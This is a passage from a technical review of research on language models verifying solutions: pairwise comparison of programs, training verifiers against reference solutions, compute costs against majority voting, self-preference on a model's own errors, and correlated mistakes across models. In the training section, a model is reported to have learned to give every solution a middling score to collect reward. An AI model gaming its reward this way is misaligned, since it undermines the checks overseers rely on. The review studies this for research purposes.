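Voting requires answers that can be matched, but two correct programs rarely have the same text, so choosing between programs depends on the scores alone. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *V1* that these scores often fail to separate good programs from bad ones. For one programming problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 16 programs, of which 4 were correct. When it scored each program in a separate prompt, it gave 12 of the 16 a score of 10 out of 10, and the one selected was too slow for large inputs. When it compared programs two at a time, a correct one ranked first. On another problem, the only correct program scored 8 and a wrong one scored 10, but the comparisons again ranked the correct one first.

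Scoring programs separately requires the model to apply the same scale in every prompt, while comparing two programs only requires it to rank them. Seeing both programs probably also helps the model find an error, because if only one is correct, the error must lie where they differ. This doesn't help when both programs contain the same error.

For each pair, the model rates both solutions from 1 to 10. The comparison gets a weight of

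w_ij = max(|r_i − r_j| / 9, τ)

where r_i and r_j are the two ratings and τ is a small minimum weight. A solution's overall score is its weighted win rate, with a tie counting as half a win. Suppose a solution beats one rival by 9 to 3 and loses to another by 6 to 7. The weights are 0.67 and 0.11, so it scores 0.67 / 0.78, or 0.86, whereas a plain win rate would be 0.5.

Sixteen solutions form 120 pairs, but the method makes at most 48 comparisons. It starts with random pairs, then makes sure every solution has been compared a minimum number of times. After that, it ranks the solutions by score and compares neighbours that haven't yet been compared, much as a Swiss-system chess tournament pairs players. Most comparisons are therefore between solutions with similar scores. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the method reached 76.3% on 131 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection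 of recent programming problems, compared with 72.5% for random pairs.

Models benefit from comparing pairs of solutions even without special training. On CodeContests, another programming benchmark, GPT-OSS-20B rose from 66.1% with separate scores to 73.3% with comparisons, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 39.4% to 46.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight candidate fixes for each of 300 real software issues. Taking the first fix solved 26.3% of the issues, choosing by separate scores solved 28.3%, and choosing by comparisons solved 33.3%. The advantage also holds when both methods use the same number of model calls. With 64 calls per problem, counting both solutions and verdicts, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on programming with comparisons and 33% with separate scores.

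The evidence on mathematics is thinner. On problems from HMMT, a high-school competition, comparing solutions beat scoring them separately by 10.0 points for GPT-OSS-20B and 6.7 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, or three and two problems out of 30. Singh and colleagues mostly leave out majority voting because it doesn't work for programs, but it does work for competition answers, so it is the baseline that self-verification should be measured against in mathematics.

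### Training a model to compare

Singh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to solve programming problems and compare its own solutions, using 24,000 problems with tests. The objective is

J = J_solve + λ × J_compare

where λ sets the weight of the comparisons. A solution earns 1 if it passes all the tests. For a comparison of solutions A and B, the model gives each a score v, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the reward is

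reward = ½ × [g(v_A, y_A) + g(v_B, y_B)]

g(v, y) = 1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise

where y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives the correct solution 0.9 and the wrong one 0.4, it earns ½ × (0.9 + 0) = 0.45.

Without the cutoff at 0.2, the model learned to give every solution a middling score. A score of 0.5 would then earn a reward of 0.5 whether the solution was right or wrong. A confident guess earns at least as much on average, but a model that can't tell right solutions from wrong ones gains nothing by making one. With the cutoff, a score of 0.5 earns nothing. But the reward also discourages scores that express real uncertainty. A model that is 70% sure a solution is right earns the most on average by scoring it 1, so its scores can rank solutions but aren't reliable probabilities.

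Training uses only pairs with at least one correct solution, to prevent the drift towards empty solutions mentioned earlier. It isn't obvious why that drift would occur, because the comparison reward can affect the solver only through the shared weights.

The baseline was trained on eight solutions per problem and the jointly trained model on four solutions and four comparisons, so both had the same number of responses. The jointly trained model's single attempts were still more accurate, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two LiveCodeBench sets and 8.7 on CodeContests. When both models chose among 16 solutions by comparing pairs, the jointly trained one led by 3.6 points on one of the LiveCodeBench sets. Much of that lead may come from better solutions, since it was already ahead by nearly 3 points on single attempts.

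A model trained to score solutions separately did worse than one trained to compare them. On one LiveCodeBench set, it reached 47.4% using its own selection method, against 53.9% for the model trained on comparisons. Training on a fixed set of solutions from the original model, instead of the model's current solutions, also lowered accuracy on every benchmark. The same change lowered verdict accuracy in RISE. Singh and colleagues did the comparison training only on code, so it's unknown whether it would help in mathematics.

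### Learning to judge from the reference solution

If every attempt is wrong, choosing among them can't help, and the model needs feedback on what to fix. A reward for accurate verdicts, like the one in RISE, doesn't directly train the model to give that feedback. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Chen Henry Wu and Aditi Raghunathan, Carnegie Mellon University, May 2026) uses reference solutions to do so. A model that can't find a flaw by itself often can when given a correct solution alongside the faulty one. The method, STV, trains the model to give the same feedback without the reference.

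The student and the teacher start as the same model with different prompts. The student sees the problem x and the attempted solution y, while the teacher also sees the reference solution y*. The student writes a verdict and feedback, and training brings its probabilities for that text closer to the teacher's:

L = E[D(V_student(· | x, y) ‖ V_teacher(· | x, y, y*))] + λ × L_verdict

D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. The second term is ordinary reinforcement learning on whether the verdict is right.

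Suppose the attempt at 47 × 36 ends in 1,592. The student gives "correct" a probability of 0.8, while the teacher, which is given the reference answer of 1,692, gives it 0.1. If the remaining probability all goes to "incorrect", the divergence is about 0.28, and it falls to 0.03 if the student lowers its probability to 0.3. The same comparison applies to the explanation, so the student also learns to mention the hundreds digit if the teacher does. But it can learn this reliably only when the error can be found without the reference answer. Otherwise, it may learn to write explanations as if it had the reference answer.

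Wu and Raghunathan tested STV with Qwen3-8B as both the solver and the starting point for the verifier. In the main experiments they trained only the verifier, so the two no longer had the same weights. The test set had about 150 mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than 20% of 32 attempts ("Hard") and about 150 that it never solved ("Hardest"). Each loop ran until the verifier accepted a solution or for 20 rounds.

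Accuracy kept improving over the 20 rounds with the STV verifier, reaching 5.5% on Hardest problems and 27.4% on Hard ones, but soon stopped rising with an untrained verifier. On Hard problems, accuracy with the untrained verifier reached 20.6%, so the gain there was about a third, although the paper describes the gain as roughly a doubling.

The science results, on problems selected in the same way from a benchmark called SciKnowEval, were much more dramatic:

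| Solver and verifier | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verifier | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, STV verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, no verifier | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, no verifier | 8.0% | 23.6% |

The comparison with the larger models isn't matched for compute, since the small model could revise its answer up to 20 times. SciKnowEval includes multiple-choice questions. If any of the test problems were multiple-choice, a rejection alone would help a lot whenever the solver kept choosing the same wrong option.

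The alternatives did much worse on the mathematics problems. Rewarding the verifier only for accurate verdicts helped slightly. Fine-tuning it on text written by the teacher didn't help, perhaps because the student then had to continue from its own wording, which it hadn't practised. Rewarding it for feedback that a second model judged to be good, as in DeepSeekMath-V2, had little effect. This test used GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's own judge, so it is only weak evidence about the original method.

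STV improved both the verdicts and the feedback. When the STV verifier and the untrained verifier accepted the same share of solutions, those accepted by the STV verifier were three to five times as likely to be right. When the researchers replaced the verdicts with correct ones, the untrained verifier's feedback raised accuracy on Hard problems by 5.2 points over only stating that the solution was wrong, and STV's feedback raised it by another 3.2 points.

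Fewer false acceptances matter most on hard problems. A formula from Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows why for the simpler case in which the solver starts afresh after each rejection. If each attempt is right with probability p, the chance of ending with a right answer within N attempts is

(p × t / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), with s = p × t + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the solver is right on a fraction p of its attempts at a problem, and the verifier accepts a fraction t of correct solutions and f of incorrect ones. If the model samples N solutions and returns a random one from those the verifier accepts, its chance of being right approaches the verifier's precision, pt / (pt + (1 − p)f), as N grows. With p at 5%, t at 90% and f at 40%, that chance can't exceed 11%, however many attempts the solver makes. Reducing f to 10% raises the limit to 32%.

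The verifier doesn't have to be as large as the solver. A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained with STV raised the 8-billion-parameter solver's accuracy on Hard problems to 26.4%, nearly as high as with the 8B verifier. Training the solver directly helped more than using either verifier. After ordinary RLVR on the same training problems, the solver got 37.2% of Hard problems right on the first attempt, compared with 27.4% for the original solver after 20 rounds of STV feedback. STV raised the trained solver's accuracy further, so the two kinds of training can be combined.

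### Training the solver inside the loop

Wu and Raghunathan then trained that solver further inside the loop, where it attempted a problem, received feedback from a frozen STV verifier and revised its solution. The reward depended only on whether the final solution was right.

The solver's accuracy improved even on its first attempt, before any feedback, rising from 36.7% to 47.7% on Hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on Hardest problems. Using the same additional compute for ordinary RLVR gave no gain. After 20 rounds of feedback, the solver trained in the loop reached 27.3% on Hardest problems, compared with 16.1% for the solver given longer RLVR training.

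Wu and Raghunathan don't isolate the cause. One plausible explanation is that feedback leads to some correct revisions on problems where every first attempt fails. Ordinary RLVR provides no training signal on those problems, but a successful revision does. Training on that revision can also improve later first attempts, because the same weights produce both.

They also tried a version without reference solutions. The solver gave itself feedback and trained on its own corrections, with a reward for the right final answer. The table averages results for Hard and Hardest problems:

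| Training of the solver | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, with its own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Continuing from the first half of a reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| In the loop, with STV feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The model's own feedback produced about four-fifths of the first-attempt gain that the specially trained verifier's feedback did, which is the paper's most encouraging result for using a single model in both roles. Practice at revising therefore seems to help the solver more than better feedback does, though better feedback has a larger effect over many rounds.

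### Would more solutions be a better use of the compute?

Comparisons between verification and voting often give both methods the same number of solutions, which leaves out the cost of the verdicts. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, count that cost as

C = S × (1 + λV)

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of verdicts on each, and λ is the length of a verdict relative to a solution. If verdicts are twice as long as solutions, 8 solutions with 4 verdicts each cost as much as 72 solutions without verdicts.

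On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B needed only a quarter as many solutions to match majority voting when a fine-tuned copy of the model judged each solution 32 times. Once the verdicts counted too, it needed eight times as much compute. Other models showed the same pattern:

| Model and test | Compute needed to match voting | Largest gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
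| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The first two models were fine-tuned to verify, while the others were only prompted to. QwQ-32B's gain is less than one problem out of 30. But voting had stopped improving by the time verification overtook it. For Llama-3.1-8B, this happened at about 128 solutions, so using any remaining compute for verdicts didn't mean giving up further gains from voting. Verification helped more on the hardest MATH problems, where the relative gain reached 30%.

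Singhi and colleagues found that, for the best results, the number of solutions should grow as C^0.57 and the number of verdicts per solution as C^0.39, where C is the compute budget. With ten times the compute, a model should generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verdicts on each.

Their method picks the solution with the highest average verdict and ignores the votes, which may understate what verification can do. Montgomery and colleagues combined verdicts with votes and still found that long written verdicts were a poor use of a small compute budget. On AIME 2025, judging 32 solutions once each with a 32-billion-parameter verifier took more than 1.5 times as much compute as writing them. Their 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, which reads a solution and outputs a single number, added only 2% to the compute. Voting with these scores beat the written verdicts at budgets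 up to about the compute needed to write 32 solutions. The scorer is a separate model, but LaSeR and RL^V also produce a verdict from a single token, so one model in both roles could save about as much compute.

No fixed division of the budget between solutions and verdicts works everywhere. Iyengar analysed solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and verdicts from eight other models. Taking nine verdicts per solution instead of one made almost no difference on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the extra verdicts added 1.2 points with 4 solutions per question and 4.8 points with 64. Singhi and colleagues' rule for dividing the budget was within 0.1 points of the best choice on MATH-500 but 1.2 points below it on GPQA. Iyengar recommends measuring the solver and verifier on a small labelled sample before dividing the budget.

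More elaborate verification doesn't necessarily beat voting. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that breaks each solution into steps, checks every step and declines to answer if a check fails. Qwen3-14B handled most stages, including solving and judging, and a second model rewrote the solutions as steps. On 100 GPQA questions, the system answered 35% of the time, and 87.6% of its answers were correct. Voting over eight solutions and answering only when enough of them agreed used about as many output tokens and was 82.9% accurate at the same answer rate. The 4.8-point difference has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so it could easily be chance.

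These comparisons concern choosing among finished solutions. To test revision, Wu and Raghunathan compared each number of revision rounds with the same number of independent attempts, from which the verifier picked one it accepted. Revision worked better for the original Qwen3-8B and the solver trained in the loop, but independent attempts worked better for the solver trained only by RLVR, which had never practised using feedback. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), majority voting over independent solutions beat repeatedly re-solving the problem on AIME 2025 for Qwen3-14B, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those models were only given a general prompt to try again, with no trained verifier to point out errors.

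## Is a model worse at catching its own mistakes than another model's?

Usually yes, at least when the model has had no training as a verifier. The best evidence comes from small models that answer questions about medical images. All six were more likely to approve a wrong answer if they had given it themselves. The cause is harder to establish, because a model that judges its own work can share several things with the solver:

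- the conversation, if it gives its verdict in the same chat as the solution
- the weights, which may lead it to misread a question the same way twice
- the model family, meaning models of different sizes that one company trained with similar data and methods
- training data common to the industry, since most companies use much of the same web text.

Asking a model to verify its own solution in a new prompt removes the shared conversation but keeps the weights and model family the same. Switching to another company's model changes both, so this comparison can't show which of the two matters.

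### Does the conversation matter?

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave models the same error in two positions. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds "The answer is 3." In the other, the user only asks the question, and "The answer is 3" appears as the start of the model's own reply, which the model can then continue. The weights are the same in both versions. Tsui measures the difference as a blind spot:

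blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training and found an average blind spot of 64.5%, meaning they were that much less likely to reach the right answer when an error was in their own reply than when the same error came from the user. For example, a model with this blind spot that reaches the right answer 60% of the time after a user's error would reach it about 21% of the time after the same error in its own reply. The errors ranged from one-line slips to long faulty solutions.

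Part of this gap may come from where the error appears in the conversation rather than who made it. The model can end its own reply right after an error, as it does in Tsui's printed example, but it has to write something after a user's message. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the position in the conversation.

Adding "Wait" after the error made the model keep writing and cut the blind spot by 89.3%. Qwen3-14B's accuracy after its own errors rose from 12% to 87% with its reasoning mode off, slightly above the 84% it reached with reasoning on. The models could therefore correct most of these errors once they continued.

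Reasoning models mostly had small or even negative blind spots, probably because their training text contains many corrections. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples removed about three-quarters of its blind spot. But R1-Distill-Llama-8B still reached the right answer only 46% of the time when a trivial error was in its own reply, compared with 91% when the error was the user's.

Tsui had planted all these errors. When Tsui presented models' actual mistakes as a user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. A correction counted only if the model gave the right answer, so these figures exclude errors that it noticed but couldn't fix. Still, moving a real mistake from the model's own reply to a user's message seems to help much less than moving a planted one.

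*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026, not the Song of *Mind the Gap*) tested longer texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, and five errors were then planted in each. The same model reviewed each text, either in the conversation that produced it or in a new session. The reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that match a planted one.

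Review in a new session scored 28.6% and review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). A second review in the original conversation scored 21.7%, reliably worse than review in the new session. The reviewer in the new session also didn't see the original request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation.

The first version of Song's paper reported a significant advantage for new sessions over a single review in the original conversation. Song later found that in one run of the single reviews, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Nobody can confirm that these descriptions came from the model, so Song excluded the run. With the run included, the difference is significant (p = 0.043). The other same-model records also lack the model's raw output, so this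 experiment is weak evidence for or against an advantage.

### Does a different reviewer find more?

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models review the same 30 texts. Given the same prompt as Claude in a new session, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.1%, which wasn't significantly higher than Claude's 28.6%. One review by GPT-5.4 and one by Claude together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64.

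This may be because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, rather than because it is a different model. On the 29 texts that allowed the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The smallest Gemini model did no better than Claude. On code, Claude had a higher F1 than any other model, which is the opposite of what would happen if reviewing its own writing were a serious handicap.

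The size of the mixed pair's advantage is also uncertain. A program matched the reviews to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main run were in English, so the program may have failed to count some of the errors Claude found. The planted errors may also differ from the mistakes Claude makes when it writes.

### Judging your own family and other families

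Lu and colleagues tested self-verification more broadly, on the models' own mistakes. The full study covers 37 models and nine datasets, including school mathematics, AIME, Sudoku, matrix multiplication and general knowledge. Its main comparison uses 21 instruction-tuned and reasoning models from the Llama3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. Each model judged its own solutions, solutions from models of other sizes in its family, and solutions from other families. It judged each solution in a new prompt, after reasoning about it.

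Verifier gains were smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from other model families. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families.

Some of this would happen even if models treated their own work exactly like other models' work. When a strong model judges its own solutions, it is judging the work of a strong solver, which limits how much it can gain.

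The false acceptance rate doesn't have this ceiling, but it depends on which questions the solver gets wrong. Suppose a strong model fails only 5 questions out of 100, all of them hard, while a weak model gives the same wrong answers to those 5 and also fails 35 easy ones. As a verifier, the strong model catches all the easy mistakes and none of the hard ones. It accepts 100% of its own wrong answers and 12.5% of the weak model's, even though its verdict on a given answer doesn't depend on which model wrote it.

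Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the models' solutions were, using a program that turns text into numbers representing its meaning. Among 108 cross-family pairs, verifiers whose solutions resembled the solver's accepted more wrong answers and had smaller gains. But two accurate models also write similar solutions because both are right, so similarity may reflect accuracy. Comparing only the models' wrong solutions would be a better test of shared mistakes.

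The family labels are also imprecise. DeepSeek models of the sizes tested are Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's responses, so some pairs labeled as different families share most of their pretraining. This could make the benefit of switching families look smaller than it is.

### Have reasoning models already done the check?

Lu and colleagues suggest that self-verification may also bring only small gains because some models have already checked their work while solving. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models wrote phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, while Llama3 and Qwen2.5 did so in only 1% to 2%.

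This could explain much of the pattern without any bias towards a model's own work. Many of the solutions Qwen3 judges from other families come from Llama3 and Qwen2.5, which rarely check their work and probably leave more careless errors to find. The errors left in Qwen3's own solutions are usually ones it already missed when checking its work.

However, the explanation relies on comparing only four model families, and those that check themselves most are also the strongest solvers. Counting phrases doesn't show that the checks removed any errors, and *First Try Matters* found that most reflections after a first answer only confirm it. A better test would give Qwen3's wrong solutions to an equally capable model from another family. Any errors that Qwen3 accepted but the other model caught would be partly specific to Qwen3, while errors they both missed might just be hard to find.

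A comparison of Qwen models before and after instruction and reasoning training fits either explanation. After training, the models accepted a larger share of their own wrong solutions and gained less from self-verification, though they got better at judging solutions from other model families. But they also got better at solving problems, especially Qwen3, so they made fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones were probably harder to catch.

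### Own errors on medical images

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates how a model treats its own errors from how difficult the question is. They tested six open models that accept images and have roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, using five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions and then judged its answers in a new prompt.

On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, with rates ranging from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. They accepted just over 80% of their right answers, so a verdict of "correct" was weak evidence that an answer was right.

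The researchers then collected 20,394 wrong answers and had all six models judge each one, without identifying the model that wrote it. Their statistical analysis accounted for differences in how lenient each verifier was, how convincing each model's errors were, and how hard each question was for each verifier. This deals with much of the problem in Lu and colleagues' comparison.

| Verifier | Odds of accepting its own wrong answer, relative to another model's |
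|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 |

These are odds ratios, not ratios of percentages. If a verifier accepts 50% of comparable wrong answers from other models, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts 70% of its own, and 8.53 means about 90%. All six results were statistically reliable. This is own-error dependence. A shared conversation can't explain it, because every verdict came from a new prompt.

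The models may accept their own mistakes because they recognise something about their own style, or because they repeat the same mistake when judging. A model that wrongly places a shadow in the left lung will probably place it there again when it judges its answer. It may reject another model's wrong answer because that answer differs from its own. Comparing how a model judges its own wrong answers and identical ones from other models would help separate these explanations.

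A smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers suggests that agreement accounts for much of the effect. The models accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, by about 10 points when the answers were right and about 18 points when they were wrong. MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio for its own errors, favoured its own right and wrong answers about equally in this test.

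The evidence that self-preference is stronger for wrong answers is less secure. The average gap is 7.1 points (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0), but it comes from three of the six models. When the researchers compared odds instead of percentage points, no single model showed a reliable difference.

Self-preference on right answers raises the true acceptance rate, so it is not harmful by itself. Verifier gain depends on the ratio of true to false acceptance. Suppose a verifier accepts 70% of other models' right answers and 50% of their wrong ones, a ratio of 1.4. If self-preference raises those rates by 10 and 18 points for its own answers, it accepts 80% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, and the ratio falls to about 1.2.

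### Looking again and asking something narrower

Jin and colleagues also had the models retry questions they had got wrong, without showing them their first answer. The second answer repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. In a stricter count that excluded answers a new check marked as right, 75.7% repeated the error, 16.0% gave a different or unclear answer, and 8.3% were right. Hiding the first answer therefore does little if the model still works from the same image and question.

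The repetition may come partly from the decoding method. A model that always outputs the most likely next word will give nearly the same answer to the same prompt each time, and Jin and colleagues used this setting in at least one related test.

The same weights did better with a different kind of check, called MirageCheck. If a second attempt disagrees with the accepted answer, the model turns the disagreement into a narrow question, such as which side of the image a finding is on. It answers that question without seeing either of the two answers, then decides in a final prompt which one the observation supports.

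MirageCheck cut the average false acceptance rate to 39.5% and the true acceptance rate to about 62%, but the ratio of true to false acceptance rates rose from about 1.15 to nearly 1.6. The method needs around nine model calls per answer. Over five rounds of revision, average accuracy stayed at about 41% with MirageCheck and fell to 38.6% with ordinary verdicts.

The 71% false acceptance rate is not a good guide to other tasks. Five models had false acceptance rates 22 to 34 percentage points lower on a sample of general image questions than on medical ones. Many mathematical problems can also be checked by a different method from the one used to solve them, while a verifier looking for a shadow on a scan mostly has to repeat the solver's work. Own-error dependence probably exists in text too, since models can repeat misunderstandings there, but these odds ratios are of little use for estimating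 its size.

### Would another company's model make the same mistake?

Another company's model is a more independent verifier only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the solver. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

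Coming from the same company added only 2 points to this agreement in the 71-model set and 7 in the larger one. Sharing a base architecture added another 8 in the larger set. Most of the agreement was therefore present even between models without these connections. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025), using a different measure of similarity, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

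Some of this agreement would occur even without shared training data, because some wrong options are tempting to any reader and answer keys contain errors. When the key is wrong, two models that both choose the correct answer are counted as making the same mistake. This would inflate the agreement between accurate models in particular.

Grouping models by company can also miss connections between them. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

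The researchers then used some models as judges, which marked other models' answers right if they matched the judge's own. The judges overrated weaker models, because they counted shared mistakes as right, and often overrated models from their own company the most. They underrated stronger models, because they marked right answers wrong whenever they had made a mistake themselves. A verifier that solves each problem again and compares answers would have the same flaws.

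For such a verifier, switching to another company's model helps less when the questions are harder. Suppose a model repeats 80% of its mistakes and so accepts 80% of its own wrong answers. If another company's model gets half of the questions the first model missed wrong, and 60% of those wrong answers match the first model's, it accepts 30% of the first model's errors. If the questions are so hard that it gets 90% of them wrong, and the same share of its wrong answers match, it accepts 54%.

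Agreement on wrong answers can be much higher in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Weaker models would also lower the vote's accuracy, but shared errors make it harder for the models that are right to outvote those that are wrong.

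### The case for a verifier that knows the solver

Lu et al. and Jin et al. tested verifiers guided only by a prompt. A verifier trained on the solver's current outputs has an advantage over them because its training data includes the solver's typical mistakes, correctly labelled.

For example, if a model misreads "a third fewer than 60" as 20 instead of 40, RISE penalizes it whenever it approves that answer. Another company's verifier may never have seen that mistake in training. This may be why the model trained with RISE gave worse verdicts when it practised on another model's solutions.

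But with GRPO, a model can learn to catch a mistake only if it at least occasionally judges that mistake correctly. This training may therefore do least to correct the misunderstandings a model holds most firmly. That could partly explain why Zhang and colleagues' trained solver accepted more of its own wrong solutions than DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but those two models are also much larger.

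A separate verifier can also train on the solver's current outputs. RL Tango, a 2025 method, trains two models together, a solver and a verifier. To measure how much sharing weights hurts performance, researchers would need to compare a setup like this with a single model that receives the same training in both roles.

Most of the comparisons described above change something besides the weights, or don't change the weights at all:

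| Comparison | Conversation | Weights | Family | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsui: model's error or user's error | Changes | Same | Same | Whether the model can stop writing after the error |
| Song: original conversation or new session | Changes | Same | Same | Whether the reviewer sees the original request |
| Song: Claude or GPT-5.4, both in new sessions | New in both | Change | Changes | Reviewer's ability |
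| Lu and colleagues: own solutions or same family's | New in both | Change | Same | Model size and solver accuracy |
| Lu and colleagues: own solutions or other families' | New in both | Change | Changes | Solver accuracy and in-chain checking |
| Jin and colleagues: own errors or other models' | New in both | Change | Usually changes | Training data and answer style |

Sareen and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of sharing weights between solver and verifier. They found that their shared and separate verifiers were about equally accurate overall, but the shared verifiers could still miss more of the mistakes the solver makes most consistently.

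None of these studies isolates the effect of shared weights on a model's ability to catch its own mistakes. Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a model to solve and verify, and a second copy only to verify, using the same solutions, labels and number of verification updates for both. Both copies would then judge the first copy's answers to new problems, and the researchers would compare how often each accepted wrong answers when both were set to accept the same share of correct ones. If the first copy accepted more wrong answers, sharing weights would be the likely cause. If the two accepted equally many, a second set of weights from the same starting model would offer little extra independence.

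## How much do shared mistakes limit repeated checking?

One way to use an imperfect verifier is to run it several times on the same answer and keep the answer only if it passes every time. DeepSeekMath-V2 did this by requiring a proof to pass 64 evaluations. If the checks made mistakes independently, a few checks would make even a mediocre verifier very reliable. But a verifier that wrongly accepts an answer once will often accept it again, so later checks usually add less than the first.

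### If checks failed independently

The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. A solver that is right 60% of the time starts with odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. With p, t and f as before, a share p × t of all answers are right and pass the check, while a share (1 − p) × f are wrong and pass. Dividing the first by the second gives

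odds after one acceptance = p/(1 − p) × t/f

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, extends this to several checks. If one check's mistakes give no information about the next one's, each acceptance multiplies the odds by the same ratio:

odds after k acceptances = p/(1 − p) × (t/f)^k

The earlier verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so each acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 2.25. Starting from 1.5, the odds rise to 3.4 after one acceptance, 7.6 after two and about 86 after five, when 98.9% of the accepted answers are right. About three further checks would cut the remaining errors tenfold. But only 59% of right answers pass all five checks.

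### Why the surviving errors are the hardest to catch

Repeated checks are independent only if the verifier is equally likely to approve every wrong answer. Suppose 50 out of 100 wrong answers contain slips and the other 50 contain misunderstandings. The verifier approves answers with slips 10% of the time and answers with misunderstandings 50% of the time. The first check lets through 5 answers with slips and 25 with misunderstandings, or 30% in all. Most of the remaining errors are misunderstandings, so the second check lets through 13 of the 30, or 43%, whereas an independent check would let through 9.

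Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, turns this into a general formula. Let a be the verifier's chance of accepting a particular wrong answer. All k checks accept that answer with probability a^k. Averaging over all the solver's wrong answers gives the k-th moment of a:

m_k = E[a^k]

If right answers always pass, k acceptances divide the odds of being wrong by 1/m_k, so

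reliability after k acceptances = p / (p + (1 − p) × m_k)

Reliability here means precision. If a is the same for every wrong answer, m_k equals f^k and the formula for independent checks applies. If a varies, m_k is larger than f^k from the second check onwards.

In Han's main example, half the answers are right, the average false acceptance rate is 30%, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The correlation would be 0 if the first verdict didn't help predict the second, and 1 if the second always matched the first. The table starts with 1,000 wrong answers and 1,000 right ones.

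| Checks passed | Wrong answers left, if independent | Wrong answers left, if correlated | Reliability, if independent | Reliability, if correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 90 | 153 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 27 | 95 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 49 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 0.006 | 18 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The correlation doesn't affect the first check. Someone who assumed the checks were independent would underestimate the share of errors by a factor of about 20 by the fifth check and about 3,000 by the tenth.

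These figures assume that a follows a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1. A wrong answer that has already passed j checks then has a (0.7 + j) / (2.33 + j) chance of passing the next one. This chance is 30% at the first check, 51% at the second, 74% at the fifth and 86% at the tenth. Extra checks still help, but once there are many, doubling their number only cuts the errors to about a third.

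### Errors that no number of checks will catch

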